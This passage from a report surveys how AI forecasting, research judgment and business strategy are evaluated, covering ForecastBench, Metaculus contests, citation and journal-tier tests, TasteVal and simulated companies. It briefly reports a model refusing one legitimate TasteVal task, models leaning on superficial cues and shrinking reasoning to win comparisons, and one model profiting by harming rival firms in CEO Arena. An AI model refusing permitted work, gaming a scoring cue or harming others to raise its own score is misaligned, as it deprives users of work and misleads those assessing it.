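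ForecastBench's published index is unsuitable for tracking progress because it includes an allowance for the average difficulty of the questions. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because the pool of questions had become harder, although none of their forecasts had changed.

The choice of questions also affects how well forecasting tests judgment. The institute values market questions because many concern unusual events with no long record to consult. Good Judgment pointed out that the questions included whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, both of which lend themselves to statistics. By Dominus's count, about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100 percent, so the crowd already considered them nearly settled.

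### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids some of these problems by having professional forecasters, whom it calls Pros, answer new questions each season. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran a contest with 173 bots and 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them.

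Metaculus combined the Pros into one team and ten bots into another. It chose the bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot could not earn its place through luck on the shared questions. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, and the score was 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the Pros gave it. For example, the bots would score about −20 if they had given the outcome 57 percent and the Pros 70 percent.

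Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average in each season with a Pro comparison:

| Season | Bots' score against Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The Pros were clearly ahead in three of the first four seasons. The summer 2026 gap had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Either team could be several points better, but a gap as large as the one in mid-2025 is very unlikely. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' large leads as evidence against parity, but that argument no longer holds after the 2026 results.

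In spring, nine of the ten individual Pros beat every individual bot, and in summer four did. Bots do better when combined, since the best one alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team in spring. But adding weak ones lowers the score, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.1.

The best systems are roughly level with the best people on both Metaculus and ForecastBench, which use different questions, human forecasters and scoring rules. Together, the two results are stronger evidence of parity on this sort of question than either would be alone.

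### Telling two good forecasters apart

An impressive result on a small set of questions can be fragile. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared its forecasters with the betting site Polymarket on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. Both scores assume that the Democrat would win Alaska, where the result was not yet known.

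In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52 percent chance and Polymarket gave him 43 percent. He won, and this race accounted for about two-fifths of the overall gap in accuracy. Iowa, Ohio and Michigan together accounted for nearly three-quarters of it, and in all three the superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket in a Democrat who won. Election results in many states tend to shift toward the same party, so 16 races provide much less evidence than 16 unrelated questions.

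The number of unrelated questions an evaluator needs is roughly

n = (2.8 × s / g)²

where g is the true gap between two forecasters' average Brier scores, and s is the standard deviation of their difference on single questions. With n questions, the evaluator has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. The uncertainty that Dominus reports for the superforecasters against the market implies an s of about 0.065. At that value, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 80 questions, a gap of 0.01 takes about 330, and a gap of 0.005 takes about 1,300.

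Cassi's lead over the superforecasters on market questions is about 0.005. Only 57 of the market questions the superforecasters answered have resolved, far too few to establish a lead that small even if Cassi had answered the same ones.

Results from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, fit this arithmetic. It compared nine AI agents on the same 1,430 questions and could tell the two agents apart in 22 of the 36 possible pairs. The agents just below the leader remained close together.

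When many systems are tested, one may beat the human score by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports this worry from surveyed superforecasters. ForecastBench accepts new entries every two weeks, so one system narrowly beating the human score is weaker evidence than several that stay above it.

### How backtests fail

According to FutureSearch, a developer who tests a prompt change in a live tournament has to wait far too long to learn whether it helped. Developers therefore use backtests on events that have already happened. FutureSearch did most of its development this way, and its agent later led the summer Metaculus contest at one point. Backtests can evidently guide useful improvements, but they are less reliable for showing that a system matches the best humans, because small faults in a backtest can make the system look better than it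 is.

The main fault is leakage, when the model has access to the outcome before it answers. Karger and colleagues warn that developers only estimate when a model's training data ends, and that later rounds of training can add newer facts. A search tool can also return an old article that someone updated after the event. Suppose a model would have a Brier score of 0.100 without leakage, but leaks let it answer one typical question in twenty perfectly. Its score improves to 0.095, a gain as large as Cassi's lead over the superforecasters.

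A model whose training data ends closer to the dates of the questions can have an advantage even if it never learned the outcomes, because knowing more recent news can help it search for more relevant things. FutureSearch could not rule out that Claude Opus 5 had this advantage in one of its backtests. Scores on the leaderboard may therefore reflect recent training as well as skill, so evaluators should compare models with similar cutoff dates or report the dates beside the scores.

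The way evaluators select questions can also reveal the answers. One ForecastBench question asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Before 2030, it can resolve only if someone gets there. An evaluator who gathers questions with distant deadlines and keeps only those already resolved will collect mostly events that happened, and a model that always answers "yes" will score well. Questions written after the fact have a related problem. Someone who asks in 2026 whether a particular small bank would fail in 2023 probably chose that bank because it did. Evaluators can avoid both problems by using every archived question with the same deadline and keeping the original wording.

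Even a careful backtest may contain too few events. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test of US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onward, with controls on what the AI could know. The AI did as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. The US central bank makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covered little more than a dozen.

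### What the score says about strategy

A forecasting question needs exact wording, a date and an agreed way to determine the outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. Forecasting its prospects required a narrower question, whether colds would become half as common by 2040. One AI system gave a probability of 7 percent and another gave 8.8 percent. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent, depending on how an ambiguity in the wording was read. The three answers are close, but nobody can score them until 2040. Until then, evaluators can only look for other signs of quality, such as whether a system's answers are consistent with one another.

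Most evidence of forecasting skill comes from shorter-term questions about familiar kinds of events. The Metaculus spring questions all resolved within about five months. Astral Codex Ten is less certain that AI forecasters would beat well-chosen human advisers on long-term, society-wide or very strange developments, which governments and AI developers often have to plan for.

Knowing what will probably happen is not always enough to decide what to do. The same author asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One system gave it a 1 percent chance and the other 2.2 percent. He still supported the idea, partly because he thought the systems were not good at such questions. Even if the chance were that low, a funder could reasonably back the treaty if its benefits would be large enough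 and a campaign could raise its chances, neither of which the forecasts estimate.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, makes a similar complaint about forecasting in general. A decision-maker has to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less so, and a single probability supplies neither. A city told that it has an 80 percent chance of a water shortage still has to choose between repairing leaks and building a pipeline. Forecasts for each option would be more useful, although only the option it picks will ever produce an outcome to score. Tests by the Forecasting Research Institute in about late 2025 found that AI systems did significantly worse on questions of this "if" kind than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

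Simulated worlds can supply some of the missing outcomes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Forecasters receive a report on a game in progress and predict what will happen next, and then the game continues. Evaluators can generate results quickly, study rare events, and replay the same position with one thing changed. But the game has fixed, written rules, so success at forecasting it is only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting politics or war.

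A good forecaster may also owe its accuracy more to thorough research than to judgment. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, now thinks that hard-to-quantify judgment matters less in forecasting than he once did. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. This ability would help anyone planning a campaign, but it would help less with a choice that has few precedents, such as which new line of research to open.

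A forecasting test also does not show whether a model can think of good options, because someone else writes the questions. Judging which events are likely is one of the abilities a strategist needs, so a model that does this badly, despite having access to current news when tested, will probably make poor plans.

Forecasting skill may also fail to carry over to AI progress, the subject that matters most for AI policy. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. A single such miss would prove little, since events with a 5 percent chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying, because an unbiased forecaster should err in both directions.

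## Research judgment tested against what happened later

Forecasting tests seldom cover everyday research choices, such as which of two methods to try first, but evaluators can score those choices in a similar way. They pick a date, give a model only the research available by then, ask it to choose between ideas or propose new ones, and compare its answers with what happened later. For example, a model might use papers from before June 2024 to predict which of two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules works more often. Experiments published after that date would show whether it was right.

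Testing research judgment against later outcomes can show that researchers were wrong, which TASTE cannot do because Baig and colleagues scored models against researchers' preferences. Choosing the outcome is difficult because nobody can measure good research judgment directly. Evaluators have used four proxies: experimental results, a paper's reception, what a field went on to publish, and what happened when someone deliberately carried out an idea.

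### Which method works better

Experimental results are the quickest outcome to obtain, because researchers have already published so many. A typical AI paper reports how its new method and several older ones performed on the same benchmarks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) had an AI model describe each method without its results, then paired methods from the same paper. They counted the method that won on more of the benchmarks as the better one. Students checked the pairs against the original papers, which left 1,585 pairs. Each had at least one method published after June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended.

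Wen and colleagues asked about each pair of methods in both orders and gave credit only if the model chose the better method both times. A model that guessed separately each time would score 25 percent, and one that guessed once and kept its answer would score 50. GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did little better. Wen and colleagues call this no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh. If GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on a quarter of the pairs, for example, it was right on 69 percent of the rest.

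Training made a large difference. GPT-4.1 scored 77 percent after training on 6,000 other pairs, using a tool to search papers from before the cutoff.

Wen and colleagues had five specialists judge each of 45 pairs about language models, spending about nine minutes on each judgment. The majority of specialists picked the better method on 22 pairs (48.9 percent), and the trained system did so on 29 (64.4 percent). With so few pairs, the system's score is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way, so its lead could be partly luck. The specialists seem to have had little basis for their judgments. On average, each agreed with the majority 75 percent of the time, but that majority included the specialist's own vote, and five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69 percent of the time.

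Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, built a larger set of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark. Under the same both-orders rule, the small open model Qwen3-8B scored 77.1 percent after training, compared with 61.1 percent for GPT-5. But within most leaderboards, Mule and colleagues put about four-fifths of each period's methods in the training set and the rest in the test set, instead of training only on methods from before a cutoff date, so the model could learn what was scoring well on that leaderboard at the time.

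They also tried 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, taken from papers published in 2024 or later. The trained model scored 45.7 percent on these and GPT-5 scored 46.0, so the trained model's advantage had disappeared. A version trained to reason before answering scored 49.1 percent on the same pairs and 67.5 percent on pairs supplied by Wen and colleagues. During training, however, its written reasoning often shrank to superficial claims, such as that one method was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates.

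Newer methods tend to beat older ones, so a model can do well on published pairs by guessing which method is newer. That doesn't help a researcher choosing between two new ideas. To look for such shortcuts more thoroughly, Wen and colleagues had a language model suggest features that might give the winner away, such as more complex mathematics or a narrower focus, and tested 289 of them. On average, their system was right on 81 percent of pairs when the feature pointed to the winner and 69 percent when it did not. The system probably gained something from cues like these, but it could still pick winners without them. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing descriptions did not mislead it much.

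Published pairs also leave out most failures. Conference papers usually report new methods that worked, while researchers have to choose among ideas that mostly won't. To test something closer to that choice, Wen and colleagues used unpublished ideas that other researchers had carried out for a study by Si and colleagues. In 21 of 33 cases (63.6 percent), their system correctly predicted whether the idea or its baseline would win. This is encouraging, but the margin of error is about 16 points, and always choosing the baseline could also score well if most of the ideas failed.

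These tests measure only part of research judgment, because the evaluator has already chosen the problem and the benchmarks. Knowing which of two methods will score higher does not help a researcher decide whether the problem is worth working on.

### Citations and journal decisions

A paper's reception depends on its question as well as its method. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project posted on LessWrong, uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper collects citations, as a proxy for research taste. It ranked 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by their citations over the first 15 months, and had models compare short summaries of the papers two at a time. The models were quite bad at predicting the ranking. The project's creators concluded that frontier models did not have superhuman research taste, though they suspected that citations were a flawed proxy.

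Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, got much higher scores. They define a paper's impact as its expected total citations over all future years, and approximate this with its citations so far. They made 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matched by field and date, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. After training on these pairs, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters picked the more cited paper in 82.7 percent of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7 percent before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent without special training, a difference too small to show which model is better. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, the trained model scored 83.1 percent.

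Part of the difference from TastyBench is that Tong and colleagues' models read real titles and abstracts. Abstracts usually include results, so the models were judging completed research, which is easier than judging a plan. TastyBench's papers also came from one narrow topic and all had at least 20 citations, which made them harder to tell apart.

Citations also depend on a topic's popularity, so a modest paper on a widely studied subject can get more of them than an excellent paper on a neglected one. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the trained model correctly predicted that a paper on a training algorithm would be cited more than one on generating training data, and its reasons included the topic's relevance and "citation momentum". The model was also 86.3 percent accurate at predicting which papers would get more online attention, though it had not been trained on that measure.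 Tong and colleagues take this as evidence of general taste, but a model that had only learned what is popular would do the same.

A better test compares papers on nearly the same topic. On 245 such pairs, training still raised accuracy by roughly 8 to 12 points, with similar gains on pairs linked to the same faculty member. The model has evidently learned more than which topics and names are popular. However, Tong and colleagues concede that some important papers attract few citations at first. The citation count of a 2025 paper can only reflect early interest.

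They also trained a second model to propose ideas that the first would favor. Three AI graders preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version 81.5 percent of the time, but nobody carried out the ideas, so this preference hasn't been checked against actual results.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations build up over years and depend partly on the prestige of the journal and the authors' networks. They use the journal's decision to publish instead. For eight social sciences, they sorted journals into four tiers and rewrote recent articles as short pitches, keeping the research question and theory but removing the methods and results. A model or person then had to guess the tier. In management research, where the test had 120 pitches and random guessing would score 25 percent, the results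 were as follows:

| Judge | Correct tier |
|---|---|
| Small Qwen model trained on 4,479 earlier articles | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of expert panels | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% |

The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and about three of them voted on each pitch. Their figure excludes 31 pitches on which the votes tied.

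The frontier models' main difficulty was assigning pitches to tiers. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87 percent of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest one. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which came from the better journal, three frontier models scored between 74 and 79 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 76 percent before training and 84 percent after. The frontier models could usually tell a better pitch from a worse one, but their boundaries between tiers did not match the field's. Similarly, the experts agreed moderately on the order of the pitches, but their agreement on exact tiers was close to chance, with a kappa of 0.05.

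A journal's tier is a doubtful standard for an idea, because editors judge the whole paper. A good question may end up in a minor journal because the data were weak, and an expert who rated its pitch highly would lose points for a sound judgment. Journals' standards also change. A model trained on decisions from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7 percent on the recent articles, compared with 58.3 percent for the same model trained on newer decisions, and it put too many pitches in the top tier. Gong and colleagues warn that models may inherit journals' preference for incremental work and dominant schools of thought.

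Wording also mattered, at least for small models. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches to brief statements of the idea, the trained GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 57.5 to 33.3 percent. The larger GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0 to 49.2 percent, so it relied less on how the pitch was written.

### What the field published next

Coming up with a research idea is harder than choosing between two finished ones. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests the harder task by giving models the recent papers on a topic and asking for five ideas that researchers would pursue next. The benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, covers 52 machine learning topics at 12 monthly cutoffs, for a total of 624 episodes. For each idea, software finds the ten most similar papers from roughly the three months after the cutoff. An AI grader then decides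 whether any of these papers matches the idea's problem and method closely enough.

The grader has to make fine distinctions when matching predictions to later papers. One model predicted an automated search for ways to break a chatbot's rules over several turns of conversation, with planned tactics. The grader counted a paper that used seven predefined attacks as a match, but not one whose system discovered its own attacks. In an earlier version of the study, eight people judging such matches agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.135.

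Some old, small models scored among the best. When each model worked from a summary of recent papers, Qwen2.5-14B had at least one idea that matched a later paper in 95 percent of episodes, compared with 76 percent for GPT-4.1 and 53 percent for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. Li and colleagues had an AI grader rate how general the ideas were, without seeing which had matched. On a scale from 0 to 12, Qwen2.5-14B's ideas averaged 6.5 and GPT-4.1's averaged 3.6. The most general ideas matched later papers about twice as often as the most specific ones, so a model can raise its score by proposing vaguer ideas. Li and colleagues could not work out how much of Qwen2.5's lead came from this, and the grader did not rate Qwen3.5's ideas.

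*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the advantage of vague proposals by comparing ideas in parts. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. The test then compared the proposals with papers from January to August 2026 on five points: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Rarer matches counted for more. If a fraction p of human papers matched another human paper on some point, that point had a weight of −log₂ p, so the weight was 1 if half of the papers matched and 4 if a sixteenth did.

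The standard is how closely the 2026 papers match one another. On average, the models' proposals reached 18 percent of that level for ideas and 26 percent for the earlier papers they cited. The proposals shared problems and motivations with human papers far more often than they shared approaches or plans. Having the models write up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap.

The human level is hard to reach because the people who wrote the 2026 papers, unlike the models, could draw on research published earlier that year. Many of their projects were also already under way when the year began. Proposals that researchers had written at the end of 2025 would be a fairer baseline. The six models did not include the strongest ones available, so the result provides little evidence about what frontier models can do.

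A more basic objection is that scoring ideas by whether they match the field's later work penalizes originality, because a good idea that nobody else has scores nothing while an obvious next step scores well. To test this, Zhong and colleagues had 11 reviewers rate 192 documents, half AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without knowing their source. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 39 overall and the human papers 49. Proposals that matched no human paper received almost the same overall rating as those that did (38 against 39) but a lower score for expected success (47 against 54). Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities.

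That is fair as a claim about the average, but a valuable original idea would be rare, and reviewers might not recognize it. Reviewers also identified 86 percent of the AI proposals as AI work, so the reviews were only partly blind. Across models, matching human ideas was a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most, so an evaluator choosing a research model by matching score would have picked it, but its proposals got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and was rated 46.9, close to the human papers.

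### Carrying the ideas out

Reviewers may also be wrong about which proposals will succeed. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, tested this directly. In the first stage of the project, reviewers had rated AI-written research ideas above those of human experts. The team then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea to carry out, written either by an expert or by an AI system. Reviewers scored the finished projects, and the team compared these scores with the earlier ones for the same ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the study's reasoning, lists the average changes, on a scale from 1 to 10:

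| Quality | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI ideas led 6.00 to 4.83 before anyone ran an experiment and trailed 4.13 to 4.78 afterward. The reversal was not statistically significant when the team treated each idea as one observation, so the study shows that the AI's lead disappeared but not that the human ideas were better.

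Reviewers of a proposal have to guess how its experiments will turn out, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results and notice missing comparisons. Si and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that the researchers had changed the AI ideas for the worse while carrying them out. Another possible cause is selection. The AI system drafted 4,000 ideas on each topic and used an AI ranker to pick the best, which may have favored ideas that sounded effective.

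The AI ideas came from a system built in 2024, so the numbers don't show how good today's models are. They are a stronger warning about judging plans before the work begins. Any panel that does this could make the same mistake, including the graders who preferred AI research designs in SnyderBench and the reviewers in IdeaTaste.

This outcome comes closest of the four to what a research manager wants to know, but it still relies on reviewers' opinions at the end, and a sound project can fail through bad luck. It also takes many hours to measure. The unpublished ideas that Wen and colleagues used took an average of 103 hours each to carry out. At that rate, 43 projects would take about 4,400 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person.

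### How long to wait

The most informative outcomes for judging research decisions tend to take the longest to arrive. A benchmark result may come within weeks of choosing a method, but it shows only that the method worked on that benchmark. It may take a decade to learn whether a new line of research was worth starting. Even waiting 15 months to count citations gives developers enough time to replace the model that made the choice, probably more than once.

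A backtest avoids the wait for later results, but it works only if those results are not in the model's training data. To score a model on five years of citations today, an evaluator would need one whose training data ended in 2021, and its judgment would be a poor guide to that of current systems. Zhong and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. Four of their six models were released in 2026 and could have been trained on some of the papers they were supposed to anticipate, but excluding them would have left only outdated models. Those four matched fewer human ideas than the two older ones, so any exposure gave them no obvious advantage.

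Evaluators can also use an early outcome as a stand-in for a later one, but they need to check that the two agree. Review scores at NeurIPS, for instance, did little to predict which accepted papers would be cited most. Early citations might do better, and evaluators could test this on old papers by checking how often those most cited after one year are still most cited after ten. The result may differ by field, and it may change if many researchers start using the same AI models to choose what to work on.

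The cleanest approach is to store a model's choices before anyone knows the outcome. Li and colleagues recommend this for future tests, and Zhong and colleagues have opened a leaderboard that will score new proposals against later papers. An evaluator could score the same stored choices after a few months by what the field has published, after a year by experimental results, and after five years by whether other researchers still use the work. If the early and late scores ranked models in the same order, evaluators would have some reason to trust early scores for the next generation of models. Another way to shorten the wait is to choose research tasks that a model can finish in hours or days and that produce a numerical result.

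## Long tasks with a measurable final result

Some research tasks take only days and end in a number, such as the accuracy of a trained model. Nobody can grade each decision along the way. A failed experiment, for example, may still have been worth running because it ruled out a dead end. But someone who makes better decisions should usually finish with a better model. Similarly, a business ends the year with a bank balance, and a game ends in a win or a loss. Evaluators can therefore test judgment by giving everyone the same starting point and resources and comparing the final results.

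### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) is the most thorough test of this kind for AI research. It measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results. It has little in common with the similarly named TASTE, in which models judged written proposals and nobody ran an experiment.

TasteVal keeps its eight tasks secret so that solutions cannot enter training data, but it publishes one task that was left out of the set. In that task, the researcher receives about 5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from uncleaned web pages in nine languages and chooses 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts unseen text, averaged over the languages. There are 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so the researcher has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu pages, and also how much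 spam to filter out of the rest.

A model could do well on such a task just by writing better code. To prevent this, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and reads a report of the results. A second agent, the Coder, writes and runs the programs. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, and it isn't told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. It is not allowed to fill in missing research decisions or suggest what to try next. Other AI models check both agents' messages for violations.

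The Researcher runs one experiment at a time until it has used 40 hours on an H100, a chip common in AI research, or until 120 hours have passed. Time spent thinking does not count toward the 40 hours. After each attempt the Researcher receives a score on one set of data, but its final result comes from another set that it never sees.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts used the same Coder under the same budgets, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. Twenty AI models made six attempts at each task.

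### The compute multiplier

The main measure is how much computing a Researcher needs to match the expert. Suppose an expert and two models have the following scores during a task, on a scale where 0 is a crude solution and 1 is the expert's final result:

| Hours used | Expert | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.60 |

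Model A needed 20 hours to reach the score that took the expert 40, so its compute multiplier is 40/20, or 2. Model B finished at 0.60, which the expert had reached after 10 hours, so its multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. The comparison always uses the lower of the two final scores, because both runs reached it. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

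This method works poorly for models far from the expert's level. Every model that finishes below the expert's first attempt gets the same multiplier. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare old models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert the results to the human scale using models that can be measured against both.

Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It needed the equivalent of about 17 hours to match 40 hours of the best expert's work, though the true figure could plausibly be between 9 and 35 hours. The interval is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight, but removing that task from the comparison made almost no difference. Fable 5.1 scored 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so either could be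 worse than the experts.

An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including computing. The model might do better if an evaluator spent as much on it as on the expert. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think more between experiments, its multiplier rose by an estimated 38 percent, although the data are also compatible with a small fall.

Dividing the work between two agents does not seem to have lowered the models' scores. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 as a Researcher and 0.80 when it did the whole job alone.

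### Two trends from the same runs

According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the compute multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled every 3.0 months, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0. They also report that the models' final score relative to the expert's, regardless of speed, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

These trends are compatible because progress on a task slows as the easy improvements run out. In the example above, Model A saved half the compute, but its final score is only 10 percent better than the expert's. The same thing happened with real models. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the relative final score rose from 0.70 to 1.14.

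A laboratory with more ideas than it has chips to test them would care most about the first trend, since a multiplier of 2 helps it as much as chips that run twice as fast. The second trend is a better guide to how good the resulting models will be. Quoting only the three-month figure makes the results seem to have improved much faster than they have.

### Optimising a metric or choosing a problem

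Every TasteVal task gives the AI a problem and a score to improve. The test therefore arguably measures skill at optimisation, while research taste also includes knowing which problems are worth solving. Hall and Myers describe the TasteVal trend as growth in AI's ability to "self-direct research", which is a broader ability than the test measures. In their own study of political science, new models' study designs were better than those in a leading scholar's published work, but their research questions were mostly less valuable. Skill at experiments is therefore weak evidence of skill at choosing what to study.

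Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. Their definition of research taste includes choosing the problem, but they claim to measure only the experimental part. They write that forecasts based on their trend are upper bounds if the other parts improve more slowly.

They also ran four tasks with the scoring method hidden, telling the Researcher only that a score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The lower figures also understate how the models compare with people, because the experts could see the scoring method. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to measure progress. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a set-aside portion of its training data, and the results often predicted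 the real score poorly. Building a good measure is part of a researcher's job, but the ordinary version of TasteVal provides one.

The models' solutions were not very original. Fable 5.0 searched the literature, classified 540 of them, and found none with a major new component. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' solutions contained no new components either, so the tasks may not reward invention within 40 hours. The transcripts also show a weakness in the models' judgment. The strongest human researchers first measured how much a score varies by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance.

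TasteVal is good evidence that the best models can now run a well-defined series of experiments about as efficiently as strong human researchers, at least on a single chip with quick and accurate feedback. Frontier research uses far more computing power, and its feedback is often slower and less clear.

### Simulated businesses

Strategy is harder to test this way because a company or government cannot repeat the same year with a different leader, though a simulated business can. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, starting with $500, and tries to finish with the highest bank balance it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds.

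In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had models run a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The company can sell to 26 groups of customers, but the model has to use sales records and complaints to work out what each group will pay. Research spending may bring results weeks later or not at all, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tests the narrower job of managing a company's money over a long period without running out.

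In Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CEO Arena*, the competitors are AI models too. Eight companies start with identical resources and share a market for 500 days, and each revises its prices, stock and spending once a week. The table gives the best model's result in each test:

| Test | Best model | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | $15,515 (GPT-6 Astra) | About $63,000, estimated for a strong human strategy |
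| Can LLM Agents Be CFOs? | $78.8 million (Qwen3.5-9B) | $152.2 million, two human experts |
| CEO-Bench | $12.6 million (Claude Fable 5, best of three runs) | $15.8 million, a fixed rule |
| CEO Arena | $116,940 profit (GPT-6 Astra) | $47,300 loss, a fixed rule |

Epoch AI notes that the estimate for Vending-Bench 2 comes from Andon Labs itself. The results suggest that models are still mediocre at running a business. Only three of the 16 models on CEO-Bench ever finished with more than the $1 million they started with, and only three of the eight in CEO Arena made money on average.

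The fixed rule on CEO-Bench is a simple program that sets prices once and concentrates on a few groups of customers. It beat the models, but Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best, whereas a model had to learn how the market worked while its money was running out. This result shows that a simple strategy could have made more money, but not that a person running the company for the first time would have found it.

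Some evidence suggests that the final balance on CEO-Bench reflects judgment. Chen and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three models that went bankrupt in every run. The two stronger models spent more of their advertising money on the most effective channels, which they had to discover for themselves, and forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately. Fable 5 was still revising its plans near the end, while the weaker Opus 4.7 decided early to cut spending and wait.

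A good result in a shared market may also come at other companies' expense. Yan and colleagues measured this by running each market again with a fixed rule in place of one model. GPT-5.6 Sol earned about $132,000 more than the rule did, but its seven rivals together earned about $221,000 less than when the rule was used. GPT-6 Astra earned $116,000 more than the rule, and its rivals gained $350,000. An evaluator who looked only at the two models' own profits, which were similar, would miss the harm to Sol's rivals. These effects varied a good deal from run to run, and their causes are still uncertain.

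### Playing against people

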